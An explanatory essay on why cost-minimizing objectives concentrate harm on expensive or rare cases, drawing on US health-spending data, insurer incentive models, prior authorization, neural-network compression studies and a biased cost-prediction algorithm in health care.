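# Why Cost-Minimizing Objectives Concentrate Harm on the Most Expensive Cases

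## What cost-minimizing systems optimize and who is in the expensive tail

A cost-minimizing objective scores decisions by an organization's total or average costs, with a lower score counting as better. Health insurers, parcel carriers and online platforms all use such objectives, sometimes as a formula in software and sometimes as a budget target that managers give to staff. These objectives appeal to organizations because they allow thousands of small decisions to be compared on one scale, and money saved on one case can pay for another. But where costs are very uneven, efforts to reduce the total often focus on a small number of cases, such as the sickest patients, the largest claims or the most remote customers.

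### Objectives, sums and whose costs count

In engineering and economics, an objective gives every available decision a number, so that a person or a program can rank the decisions and pick the best. If an organization handles n cases and case i costs it cᵢ, the total is C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, and the best decision is the one that makes C smallest. A dollar saved on a hospital stay lowers C as much as a dollar saved on stationery. Dividing C by n gives the average, and as long as the set of cases stays fixed, the sum and the average rank decisions identically. The rankings can differ once the organization can choose its cases. Dropping any case that costs something lowers the sum, but it lowers the average only if that case cost more than the average. A business also earns something on each case, so its gain from dropping one is the cost minus the revenue.

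C totals the costs of the operator, the organization whose costs the system minimizes, and it is not always obvious who that is. *Risk Selection, Risk Adjustment and Choice* (Ellis and Fernandez, 2013) offers a test for health care: the insurer, in the economic sense, is whoever bears the cost of one more office visit, hospital admission or drug during the current contract period. That may be an insurance company, an employer, a government agency, a group of doctors or an uninsured patient. Costs that fall on anyone else, such as a patient's missed wages or an afternoon spent waiting for a parcel, are left out of C unless a law, a contract or the loss of a customer makes the operator bear them.

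### How uneven the costs are

Health spending is the best-measured example of skewed costs. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) runs the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which records what a nationally representative sample of people and their insurers paid for care during the year. The agency's most recent brief on the subject, *Concentration of Healthcare Expenditures and Selected Characteristics of People with High Expenses* (Hernandez-Viver and Mitchell, 2025), ranks people by their spending in 2022 and reports the following.

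| Group, ranked by spending in 2022 | Share of all spending | Spending needed to fall in the group | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 21.7% | $80,990 or more | $147,071 |
| Top 5% | 49.7% | $30,206 or more | $67,321 |
| Top 10% | 65.9% | $16,202 or more | $44,595 |
| Bottom 50% | 2.8% | less than $1,361 | $374 |

Average spending was $6,765 per person, but almost nobody's spending was close to that. The expensive tail is the small share of cases that account for a large share of total cost. Here, the most expensive 5 percent of people account for about half. Cutting spending on that group by 6 percent would save more than ending all spending on the lowest-spending half of the population.

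The top 5 percent's share of spending stayed between 48.3 and 52.9 percent from 2018 to 2022, including during the pandemic. *How Do Health Expenditures Vary Across the Population?* (2026), an analysis of the survey's 2023 data by the health policy organization KFF, again puts the top 5 percent at nearly half of all spending, with an average of $72,918 each. About 14 percent of people had no health spending that year, according to *Nearly half of all health spending in US comes from 5%* (2026), a trade-press account of the KFF analysis in BenefitsPRO.

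Spending is also skewed among children alone, so the skew does not come only from grouping old and young people together. *How Medicaid spending varies across children* (McKay and Leo, 2026) covers children in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The program spent $300 or less a year on half of them. Children in the top 1 percent by spending averaged 40.4 office visits at $285 each, compared with 1.5 visits at $45 each for children in the bottom half.

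Older people are overrepresented in the expensive tail. People aged 65 and over made up 18.1 percent of the population that Hernandez-Viver and Mitchell studied, but 40.5 percent of the top 5 percent by spending. Three quarters of adults in the top 5 percent had two or more chronic conditions from a list that AHRQ tracks, against fewer than a quarter of adults in the bottom half. The most common conditions in the tail are ordinary ones, with high blood pressure first and high cholesterol second. A combination of several illnesses, or a costly treatment such as surgery, tends to set these patients apart more than any single rare diagnosis.

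Patients in the top 5 percent paid 8.0 percent of their bills out of pocket, while people in the bottom half paid 26.2 percent. So insurers and public programs have the most at stake in the tail. These figures combine payments from every source, so a person with two insurers may cost each of them less than the total suggests. The survey also leaves out people in institutions such as nursing homes.

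Some of this cost arrives without warning, as after a car crash, but much of it can be foreseen. Ellis and Fernandez stress that expected spending is also highly skewed, because some people are predictably more expensive than others. An operator that can foresee a high cost can try to avoid the person before any bill arises. Otherwise, it has to wait and act on the bill itself.

### Three different tails

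The most expensive patients and the patients who most need help are overlapping but different groups, and an operator's accounts identify only the first. A third group is the people who lose most from how the system treats them. Cost is what the operator pays, need is how badly off a person is without help, and loss is how much worse off a particular decision leaves them.

Sometimes all three are true of the same person. For example, a woman has had a severe stroke, and her doctors want her to spend several weeks in a rehabilitation hospital. Her stay will be among the largest bills her insurer receives that month, she is among its sickest members, and if the insurer sends her home early, she may never walk again.

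In another hypothetical plan, one member takes a brand-name drug that costs $60,000 a year, although a cheap generic would work just as well for her. She is far into the expensive tail but would lose nothing if the plan made her switch. A second member is healthy apart from a dangerous allergy and needs an adrenaline injector that costs a few hundred dollars. Refusing to cover it would save the plan almost nothing and could kill him. The sickest member may be a man with advanced heart failure who costs the plan little because his family nurses him at home.

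Survey data roughly confirm the gap between cost and need. According to KFF's *Health Care Costs and Affordability*, people who described their own health as fair or poor were 11 percent of the US population in 2022 and accounted for 27 percent of health spending. Almost three quarters of the spending was therefore on people who called their health good or better. Self-described health is a crude measure of need, since somebody may feel well because of a successful operation. Care that people go without is a clearer sign of the gap, because they need it but it adds nothing to spending. Three in four uninsured adults told KFF that they had skipped or put off needed care in the past year because of its cost.

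### Pressure and neglect

A rule that minimizes a total can fail people in two quite different ways, and ordinary business has examples of both.

The owner of an all-you-can-eat restaurant charges every guest $20. Most guests eat about $8 worth of food, but one regular eats $45 worth and stays all afternoon. The owner starts bringing out that guest's favorite dishes more slowly, then sets a ninety-minute limit, and finally asks the guest to eat somewhere else. The owner is applying pressure, which here means trying to refuse, shorten or drop a case because its high cost makes the saving large.

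A shoe shop chooses its stock so that as few visitors as possible leave without a pair that fits. A man with size 16 feet never finds anything there. The staff would happily sell to him, but he is one visitor in several thousand, so stocking his size would hardly change the number who leave without shoes. This is neglect, meaning poor service to a rare kind of case because errors there barely change the average.

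The big eater accounts for much of the restaurant's total, while the man with large feet barely affects the shop's. The two cases can look alike from the outside because both men get a bad deal for having unusual requirements. But the restaurant owner recognizes the big eater and spends time on the problem, while the shop may never learn that the other man came in. Giving more weight to the size 16 customer would therefore get him his shoes, whereas giving more weight to the big eater's food bill would make the restaurant turn him away sooner.

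A patient with a rare disease may need a drug so expensive that the insurer examines every refill, and the same patient may depend on diagnostic software whose developers had almost no examples of the disease.

### How an operator comes to minimize a total

A health insurer collects its revenue before it knows what care its members will need, then pays their claims from that revenue. Once revenue is fixed, the year's profit depends on total claims and overheads, so managers watch total claims.

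A delivery network also sets most of its prices in advance. Its planning software searches for the routes with the lowest total of driver hours, distance and fuel. A farmhouse twenty kilometers off the main road adds more to that total than a flat in a building where the driver already has thirty parcels to deliver.

A recommender system is software that picks which videos, songs or products to show each user. Its developers typically train it on records of past behavior to minimize its average prediction error across all the records. The "cost" here is prediction error, not money, but the platform has a commercial reason to reduce it because good predictions keep people on the service.

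### Fixed payment per member, Medicare Advantage and prior authorization

Much of the evidence on pressure comes from American health insurance, particularly from capitation, or fixed payment per member. Under capitation, the payer pays a set amount per person per period, however much care the person uses. Under fee-for-service, it pays for each visit, test or operation. *Physician payment methods* (Rudmik, Wranik and Rudisill-Michaelsen, 2014) describes the incentives each method creates for doctors. Fee-for-service rewards doctors for doing more, including things the patient may not need, and gives them no financial reason to avoid costly patients. Capitation removes the reward for unnecessary treatment but gives doctors a reason to take on healthy patients and to turn away sicker ones or refer them elsewhere.

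Whether doctors act on that reason is less clear. Rudmik and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which doctors, after a move to capitation, referred more patients to private clinics for services they could have provided themselves. They also cite a Canadian comparison that found no difference in patient demographics between the two kinds of practice, though the capitated practices offered less after-hours care and their patients visited emergency departments more. They conclude that natural experiments do not solidly support the theory. Ellis and Fernandez give a reason to expect mixed results. They argue that operators act on a motive to select patients only where they have the choices, information and tools to do so, and where law and professional ethics allow it.

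The same logic applies to insurers. Medicare is the US federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities or kidney failure. Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative, the government pays a private plan a fixed monthly sum per member to provide Medicare benefits. The sum does not depend on how many services the member uses, and the plan bears the risk if costs exceed it (Congressional Research Service, *Medicare Advantage (MA)*, 2026). The plan is the operator because it pays for each additional hospital admission.

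Medicare Advantage covered 55 percent of eligible people in 2025 and received $494 billion in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2024), a guide from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. By February 2026 the program had just over 35 million members, according to a KFF analysis reported in HME News' *Growth in Medicare Advantage enrollment slows down*.

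MedPAC estimates that the government pays Medicare Advantage plans an average of 14 percent more per person than it would spend on similar people in traditional Medicare, or $76 billion extra in 2026 (cited in Freed, Biniek and colleagues, *Medicare Advantage in 2026*, 2026). The extra money does not remove the incentive to refuse care. A plan receives the same monthly payment whether or not it approves a particular hospital stay, so refusing saves it the cost of the stay at any level of payment. Risk adjustment, which pays plans more for members whom the government expects to cost more, makes those members more attractive to enroll, but does not by itself change how much a plan saves by refusing them a given service once they have joined.

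A plan can act on that saving mainly through prior authorization, which requires the insurer to approve a service before it is given. The doctor's office sends a request with the diagnosis and supporting records, and the insurer's staff or software compare it with the plan's coverage criteria. The insurer then approves the request, asks for more information or refuses it, and the patient or doctor can appeal a refusal. Insurers defend the practice as a check on useless or harmful treatment, which is a reasonable worry given the incentives of fee-for-service medicine. But because each review takes staff time, insurers gain the most from reviewing expensive services, where a wrongful refusal also saves them the most. Whether insurers refuse costly care more often than medical need explains is an empirical question.

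### Explanations and remedies

There are three competing explanations for why harm would concentrate in the expensive tail. The first is that someone told to reduce a total made up of very uneven costs will put the most effort into the largest cases, even if they wish the patients or customers no harm. The second blames the choice of what to count. If the total included the patient's lost health or the customer's lost day, minimizing it would often protect the costly case. The third holds that the last dollar does the least good in the most expensive cases, so even large savings there do comparatively little damage.

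One kind of proposed remedy changes the objective so that the worst outcomes weigh more than they do in a plain sum or average. The other lets the operator keep minimizing its costs but restricts what it can refuse, or sets payment rules that make costly cases worth keeping.

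## The view that adding up costs is enough to produce the harm

On this view, the harm can arise without malice, bad data or faulty software. An operator has limited hours to spend on lowering its total costs, and an hour spent on an expensive case usually saves more than an hour spent on an inexpensive one.

### How a total directs effort to the tail

Suppose an operator has 100 cases, of which 95 cost $100 each and five cost $10,000 each. The total is $59,500, and the five expensive cases account for 84 percent of it. To cut the total by 10 percent, a manager has to save $5,950. Taking all of that from the five expensive cases would reduce their costs by about 12 percent, while taking it all from the other 95 would reduce theirs by about 63 percent. A manager could probably shorten a hospital stay by 12 percent much more easily than take 63 percent out of a routine office visit.

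However, adding up costs does not by itself direct the cuts at expensive cases. If savings took no effort, the manager would cut both kinds of case wherever possible, since every dollar counts the same. But suppose a reviewer costs $50 per case and can trim any bill by a tenth. Reviewing an expensive case then saves $1,000 for $50 of work, while reviewing a cheap one saves $10 and loses $40. Even if the reviewers worked for nothing, going through all 95 cheap cases would save $950, which is less than they could save on one expensive case. So the view depends on two premises, that somebody wants to reduce a total and that acting on a case costs about the same whatever its size. The second is roughly true of most paperwork. A complicated patient's file takes longer to read than a simple one, but not a hundred times longer.

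Real costs are less lopsided than these. The 5 percent of people with the highest costs account for about half of American health spending, so an operator could save 10 percent of the total by cutting about 20 percent from either their spending or everybody else's. Cutting everybody else's would mean dealing with 19 times as many people.

### When refusing a claim pays

An insurer that requires prior authorization can go further than trimming a bill and refuse it. Whether that saves money depends on five quantities:

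- c, the cost of the service
- a, the appeal rate, meaning the share of refusals that patients or their doctors appeal
- o, the overturn rate, meaning the share of appealed refusals that end in approval
- r, the cost of reviewing the request and issuing the refusal
- p, the expected penalty per refusal, which averages fines, lawsuits and lost customers over all refusals

Approving the request without a review costs the insurer c. Refusing it costs r + p, and the insurer still pays c if the patient appeals and wins, which happens with probability a × o. The expected cost of refusing is therefore r + p + aoc, and refusing is cheaper when

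r + p + aoc < c, or c(1 − ao) > r + p.

The left side of the second inequality is the part of the bill the insurer can expect to avoid, and the right side is the cost of avoiding it. Dividing both sides by 1 − ao gives a threshold, (r + p)/(1 − ao), and refusing any bill above it saves the insurer money on average.

In a hypothetical example, patients appeal one refusal in five and win half of those appeals, so ao is 0.1. With a review cost of $150 and an expected penalty of $30, the threshold is 180/0.9, or $200. An insurer with the 100 cases above would refuse all five $10,000 claims, gaining $8,820 on each, and would refuse none of the 95 small claims.

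Appeals protect expensive claims only if patients almost always appeal and win. If patients with large claims appealed nine in ten refusals and won nine in ten appeals, the threshold above which refusal is profitable would rise to about $950, and refusing a $10,000 claim would still easily save the insurer money. The insurer would eventually pay most of those claims, but only after patients had waited for their appeals. At the original appeal rates, the expected penalty would have to rise from $30 to $8,850 to make refusing a $10,000 claim unprofitable.

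The inequality has no term for harm to the patient. It gives the same result for a stroke patient's stay in a rehabilitation hospital and a brand-name drug with an equally good generic if the two cost the same. Harm can affect the result indirectly, since badly harmed people have more reason to appeal and courts may award them damages. But somebody recovering from a stroke may be too ill to appeal, which lowers a and makes the refusal more profitable.

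For the same reason, we cannot conclude from the rule that the refused patients deserved the care. Some expensive treatment is wasteful. *Provider Payment Systems and Incentives* (Acquatella, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of Epogen, an anemia drug for dialysis patients that was the largest drug expense in the part of Medicare that covers outpatient care. Medicare used to pay providers more for each dose than it cost them, and they gave more than patients needed. When Medicare folded the drug into a fixed payment, its use fell. A provider's accounts would look much the same if it had stopped giving doses that patients did need.

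The derivation also does not show that every sum of costs would produce the harm. Let h be the patient's loss, in dollars, if a refusal stands. An operator that added h to its own costs would refuse only when (c − h)(1 − ao) > r + p. Whenever h is larger than c, the left side is negative and the operator never refuses, however large the bill. This operator still minimizes a total, so the pressure in the original rule comes from adding up costs while leaving out the patient's loss.

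Cheaper review changes who gets refused. Suppose software cuts the cost of a review from $150 to $15. The threshold falls from $200 to 45/0.9, or $50, so the insurer now gains $45 by refusing each $100 claim. It goes from refusing five claims to refusing all 100. About 91 percent of its savings still come from the five expensive claims, but 95 percent of the refusals now fall on people with ordinary claims, whom high review costs had protected. If the insurer has to review every request anyway, the cost of review no longer affects which claims it refuses, and the threshold falls to about $33.

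### Creaming, skimping and dumping

Health economists derived similar rules long before automated review, when they studied how a hospital or clinic would respond to receiving the same price for patients whose treatment costs differ. In 1998, Randall Ellis modeled three responses. Creaming means giving low-cost patients more or better care than they need, skimping means giving high-cost patients too little, and dumping means refusing to treat high-cost patients at all.

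*Incentives in Healthcare Payment Systems* (Ma and Mak, 2019) shows how each behavior follows from the provider's profit. The simplest is dumping, which means refusing unprofitable patients. Treatment costs rise with the severity of the illness while the price stays fixed, so the provider loses money on every patient beyond some severity and will refuse those patients if it can.

A provider can cream and skimp without refusing anyone. It chooses how good its care will be for patients at each level of severity, and better care attracts more of them. It gains by improving care until the profit on the extra patients no longer covers the cost of the improvement. If the provider is paid $5,000 per patient, a patient who costs $2,000 to treat yields a profit of $3,000, so the provider has reason to offer such patients short waits and long appointments. A patient who costs $4,900 yields only $100,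 which covers very little. When patients cost more than $5,000, the provider gains by making their care worse, because fewer of them will come. In Ellis's model, a provider that dumps severe patients also skimps on severe patients.

Whether uneven costs lead to harm depends on who bears them. If the payer reimburses whatever each treatment costs, a severe patient is no less profitable than a mild one, and as Acquatella and colleagues note, the incentive to select patients should disappear. Providers then have little reason to economize, and Ellis's model predicts too much care for everyone. Uneven costs give an operator a reason to avoid or underserve the most expensive cases only when the operator has to cover those costs and its revenue does not rise to match.

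The evidence that providers behave this way is limited. Ma and Mak call the measured amount of dumping generally small and the evidence on creaming and skimping sparse. They cite a study by Newhouse and Byrne, which found that hospital stays became shorter after Medicare introduced fixed hospital prices in 1983, partly because high-cost patients moved to hospitals that were exempt from those prices. A study of state Medicaid programs by Frank and Lave fits the model more closely. It found that fixed payment was associated with longer stays for healthier patients and shorter stays for sicker ones.

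### The implicit price of a service

An insurance plan controls care less directly than a clinic does, but it decides how much to spend on each service. In *Measuring Adverse Selection in Managed Health Care* (1998; final version published 2000), Frank, Glazer and McGuire worked out what a profit-maximizing plan would decide.

In their model, the plan gives each service a budget, and clinicians spend it on the patients who will benefit most. The implicit price of a service, qₛ, is the benefit a patient gets from the last dollar of care the budget allows. If qₛ is 1, the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of benefit, which is the efficient level. If qₛ is 3, patients are going without care worth nearly three dollars to them for every dollar it would cost. Patients don't see this price. Ellis, Martins and Zhu (2017), in *Demand elasticities and service selection incentives among competing private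 health plans*, compare the arrangement to a school cafeteria with free food, where staff control how much salad or dessert the children eat by deciding how much to offer.

A tighter budget for service s has two effects on the plan's profit. It saves money on the members who use the service. It also makes the plan less attractive to people who expect to need the service, so fewer of them join. The plan gains most by tightening the budget until the next dollar saved would cost it a dollar of profit from the people who stay away. If a tighter budget cuts everyone's use of the service by the same percentage, that point is

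qₛ = Σ nᵢmᵢₛ ÷ Σ Φ′ᵢmᵢₛπᵢ,

where each sum runs over all the people who might join, and

- nᵢ is the probability that person i joins the plan
- mᵢₛ is what the plan would spend on service s for that person
- Φ′ᵢ is how much the probability of joining rises for each extra dollar of benefit the person expects
- πᵢ is the plan's profit on the person, meaning its revenue for them minus its spending on all their care

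The numerator is the plan's expected spending on the service, which measures how much there is to save. The denominator measures how much profit the service attracts. It is large if the people who use the service are profitable and quick to change plans, so the implicit price is low and care is generous. If the users mostly lose the plan money, the denominator is small and the plan rations the service tightly.

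For example, suppose a plan could attract equal numbers of healthy and sick people, who are equally likely to join and equally responsive to better care. The plan earns $3,000 on each healthy member and loses $600 on each sick one. A healthy member uses $300 of sports physiotherapy and $100 of diabetes care, and a sick member uses $100 of physiotherapy and $300 of diabetes care. The numerator is the same for both services. The denominator is 300 × 3,000 − 100 × 600 = 840,000 for physiotherapy and 100 × 3,000 − 300 × 600 = 120,000 for diabetes care. The implicit price of diabetes care is therefore seven times as high, although the plan spends the same amount on both. If the loss on each sick member grew to $1,000, the denominator for diabetes care would fall to zero, and the plan would gain by offering as little diabetes care as the law allowed.

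The model gives good reason to think that harm can occur without malice. According to the paper quoted in Healthcare Economist's blog summary, *Measuring adverse selection in managed health care* (2006), managers set budgets with profit in mind, and clinicians "do the best they can for patients" within those budgets. A doctor in an underfunded diabetes clinic may be entirely devoted to its patients.

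An insurer can deter unprofitable patients without knowing which individuals are sick. According to *The goal of risk equalization in regulated competitive health insurance markets* (van de Ven, Hamstra and colleagues, 2022), it only needs to know that people with a certain disease lose it money and care about the quality of a certain treatment. It can then decline to contract with the hospitals that have the best reputation for that treatment, which gives hospitals less reason to earn such a reputation. If every insurer does this equally well, none ends up with healthier members than its rivals, and the sick get worse care everywhere.

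In this model, a plan's incentive to skimp on a service depends on more than the service's cost. It also depends on what Ellis and colleagues call predictability and predictiveness. Predictability is how well people can foresee their own use of a service, and predictiveness is how well expected use of the service predicts the plan's profit or loss on a person. Treatment after a car crash is very expensive, but hardly anyone chooses a plan for its trauma surgeons, so having bad surgeons would not bring a plan healthier members. People with diabetes or multiple sclerosis know what care they will need, so poor care for those diseases can discourage them from joining.

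All these results concern incentives. A 2024 review, *A framework for ex-ante evaluation of the potential effects of risk equalization*, notes that predicting actual spending on a service also requires assuming that insurers maximize profit, decide service by service, and expect consumers to respond in a particular way. An insurer that misjudges its customers, or whose managers care about more than profit, could set quite different budgets.

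### One setting for everybody

Neglect needs a different example, since the people who suffer it may cost the operator nothing extra. Suppose that a manufacturer has to ship a device with one fixed setting, x. For 95 percent of users the ideal value is 0, and for the other 5 percent it is 10. The manufacturer takes each user's loss to be the squared distance between x and that user's ideal, and looks for the lowest average:

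0.95x² + 0.05(10 − x)².

The slope of this expression is 1.9x − 0.1(10 − x), which is zero at x = 0.5. The majority then lose 0.25 each and the minority lose 90.25 each, or 361 times as much.

The manufacturer's calculation includes the minority, whose losses make up 95 percent of the remaining average, 4.51 out of 4.75. But moving the setting to 0.6 would lower their contribution to the average by 0.0945 and raise the majority's by 0.1045, so the average would get worse. As the minority shrinks, it affects the setting and the average less. If only one user in a thousand wanted 10, the best setting would be 0.01, and that group's losses would add just 0.1 to the average. The best setting also depends on how loss is measured. With plain distance instead of squared distance, it is exactly 0 for the original users. Minimizing the worst-off group's loss would give a setting of 5.

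This example supports the view better than the refusal rule did. Counting the patient's loss could reverse the decision under that rule, but here the average already includes every user's loss in full, and 5 percent of users still get a setting that is nearly useless to them.

They do so because one value has to serve everyone. If the device could tell the two groups apart, the manufacturer would set it to 0 for one group and 10 for the other. Every loss would then be zero, and so would the average. A sensor that correctly classified nine in ten users from each group would help less. Because the majority is much larger, about two thirds of the users it labeled as minority would actually belong to the majority, and the best setting for everyone with that label would be about 3.2. The minority's average loss would fall from 90.25 to about 51, and the majority's would rise from 0.25 to about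 1.

Average-loss training, which fits a model by minimizing its mean error over all the examples, has the same problem. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe, 2022) demonstrates it on artificial data, with 80 percent of the points from one group and 20 percent from another. A straight line could separate the two classes perfectly within either group, but no single line could do so for both. After average-loss training, a model limited to one line classified about 89 percent of the majority correctly and 54 percent of the minority, little better than chance. A model that knew each point's group and used a separate line for each group could have classified both perfectly.

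A large neural network can in principle learn many such distinctions. Whether it learns the rare ones depends on how many examples it is trained on and on its capacity, which operators have a financial reason to reduce.

### Compressed neural networks

Operators often compress a neural network before running it to save memory, energy and hardware. A network's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Engineers usually judge the compressed network by its average accuracy, which tends to drop only slightly.

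In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to train 30 networks at each level of pruning. They then tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall accuracy.

| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significantly different change |
|---|---|---|
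| None | 76.68% | – |
| 50% of weights pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% of weights pruned | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 72.60% | 637 |
| Quantization to 8-bit whole numbers | 76.46% | 119 |

With a significance threshold of 5 percent and 1,000 classes, chance would produce about 50 such results, so 119 is a modest excess and 637 is a large one. Some classes did better than the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains. The researchers also asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images. Among the images on which pruned and unpruned networks tended to disagree, a fifth had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 percent of the others. Part of the measured loss therefore came from pruned networks no longer reproducing mistakes in the data.

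A year later, for *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs. Blond men made up 0.85 percent of the training images, and blond people not labeled male made up 14 percent. Pruning 95 percent of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73 to 93.39 percent. But the false-positive rate, the share of people without blond hair whom the network classified as blond, rose by 49.54 percent for men and by 6.32 percent for everyone else.

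That contrast is less dramatic than it sounds. The men's false-positive rate rose from 0.93 percent to about 1.4 percent but stayed well below the rate for everyone else, and the total error rate rose by almost the same proportion in both groups. The results before compression are more telling. The uncompressed networks missed 63 percent of blond men, compared with 19 percent of other blond people. Training on average loss had already left the rare group with a high miss rate, and pruning raised it to about 68 percent.

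Those networks are small and old by current standards. The nearest modern equivalent is quantization of language models, which lets people run them on ordinary computers. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 language models of 0.35 to 14 billion weights at several levels of quantization in *Saying, Not Knowing*. They asked each model to define 429 rare English words and, separately, to use each word in a few sentences.

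At the harshest compression level, about 2.6 bits per weight instead of the usual 16, models with fewer than two billion weights lost between 20 and 67 percent of the definitions they had originally got right. Most of them could still use the words in sentences. One version of IBM's Granite model, with a billion weights, correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song before compression. Afterwards it described the word as a probable misspelling of "dire" and wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe". The researchers also tested the small models on 100 common words, to check whether the task as a whole had become too hard. All eight models lost more on the rare words than on the common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in six.

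Most models above about three billion weights lost little even at the harshest level, and the worst of these lost 14 percent of its definitions. Three of the 27 models broke down and could do neither task, which is a different kind of failure because it affects every case. At the popular setting of about four bits per weight, no model with a billion weights or more showed a significant loss.

Singh and colleagues also compared the losses with perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text on average. At the harshest level, perplexity rose by similar amounts in two models, 44.7 percent and 47.6 percent, but the first model lost 3.6 percent of its definitions and the second lost 43.6 percent. An operator who looked only at perplexity would have thought the two models about equally damaged.

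An operator can also save money by routing, which means sending most queries to a small model and only the hard ones to a large one. If the routing software scores the small model's answers by fluency, it will probably miss errors like the one about dirges. This is an inference from the behavior of single models, since Singh and colleagues did not test routing.

Other work suggests that rarity matters less than the kind of compression and task. *ACE-Compression* (2026) compared broad academic knowledge with obscure knowledge about particular people and characters. Compression damaged the obscure knowledge more, but the gap was modest under quantization and wider under pruning, which removes weights. In *UniComp* (2026), quantized models kept more than 97 percent of their scores on knowledge tests and lost more on hard reasoning and on languages other than English. After pruning, one model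 with eight billion weights kept 84 percent of its knowledge score but only 40 percent of its reasoning score. Compression may therefore harm users with difficult questions more than users with unusual ones.

One set of results contradicts the idea that compression removes rare facts first. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with eight or nine billion weights and tested them on questions about famous and obscure subjects. Mild compression preserved both kinds of knowledge at similar rates, but harsher compression removed a larger share of what the models knew about famous subjects than about obscure ones. Perhaps many of the few obscure questions that a model gets right are easy to guess, and the model can still guess them after compression.

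Before any compression, the models' accuracy was already about 30 percentage points higher on famous subjects than on less famous ones. They remained more accurate on famous subjects after compression, unless it had ruined them altogether. As with the blond men, most of the gap came from the original training, and compression added comparatively little.

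## The view that the fault lies in what is counted as a cost

A second explanation of the harm is that operators count the wrong thing as a cost or leave something out. On this view, adding up costs is harmless if the operator counts the right ones. For example, counting the patient's loss can reverse an insurer's decision to refuse care.

An objective that counts the wrong thing usually relies on a proxy, a measured quantity such as spending that stands in for the intended one, such as health need. If an objective leaves something out, the omission is often an externalized cost, one that the operator's decision creates but somebody else pays.

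*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) traces how spending became a proxy for benefit in programs that offer extra care to patients with complex illnesses. A hospital wants to enroll the patients who would benefit most, but nobody can observe that benefit in advance. Developers therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Many then equate the greatest needs with the greatest costs, which software can predict from past bills. But two equally sick patients will have different bills if one has trouble getting to a doctor.

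### An algorithm that predicted spending

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of these programs at a large academic hospital. The program gave patients access to dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. To choose patients, the hospital used a commercial algorithm that predicted each patient's total medical spending for the following year from a year of insurance claims. The algorithm used diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending for enrollment. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the program would help.

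The researchers had the algorithm's scores, insurance claims and medical records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black insured patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted costs well. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Across the range of scores, they also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

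The difference arises because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, lack of time for appointments because of work or childcare, distrust of the health system, and worse treatment by doctors. Comparing average spending would have hidden the problem, because Black patients had more illnesses and so cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540).

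To estimate how many Black patients the program was missing, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Black patients' share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

A working program would probably not achieve that, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a hospital would have to predict. The researchers therefore also trained three new algorithms on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The algorithms differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile. Avoidable costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

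| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, and those patients as a group accounted for almost as much avoidable cost. So even a hospital that cared only about preventing expensive emergencies had little reason to predict total cost and would have done better to predict avoidable cost.

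Doctors corrected little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had enrolled people at random among those with similar scores. If it had enrolled the same number of patients with the worst predicted health, 29.2 percent would have been Black.

### What the vendor and later auditors did

The researchers took their results to the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The two teams then kept the algorithm's inputs and training method but changed its target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

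This is the best evidence for the view. The new algorithm still minimized prediction error, and most of the gap disappeared when it predicted something else. However, the new target included health, so the algorithm was bound to do better on a measure of health. The 84 percent figure also describes only a retrained model's scores. A hospital would have to use the model to enroll patients before anyone could tell whether those patients became healthier.

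Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. The company replied that its cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." That was true, but the researchers objected to using predicted cost to decide who needed help. Obermeyer told WIRED that the company had confirmed the problem and was working on it.

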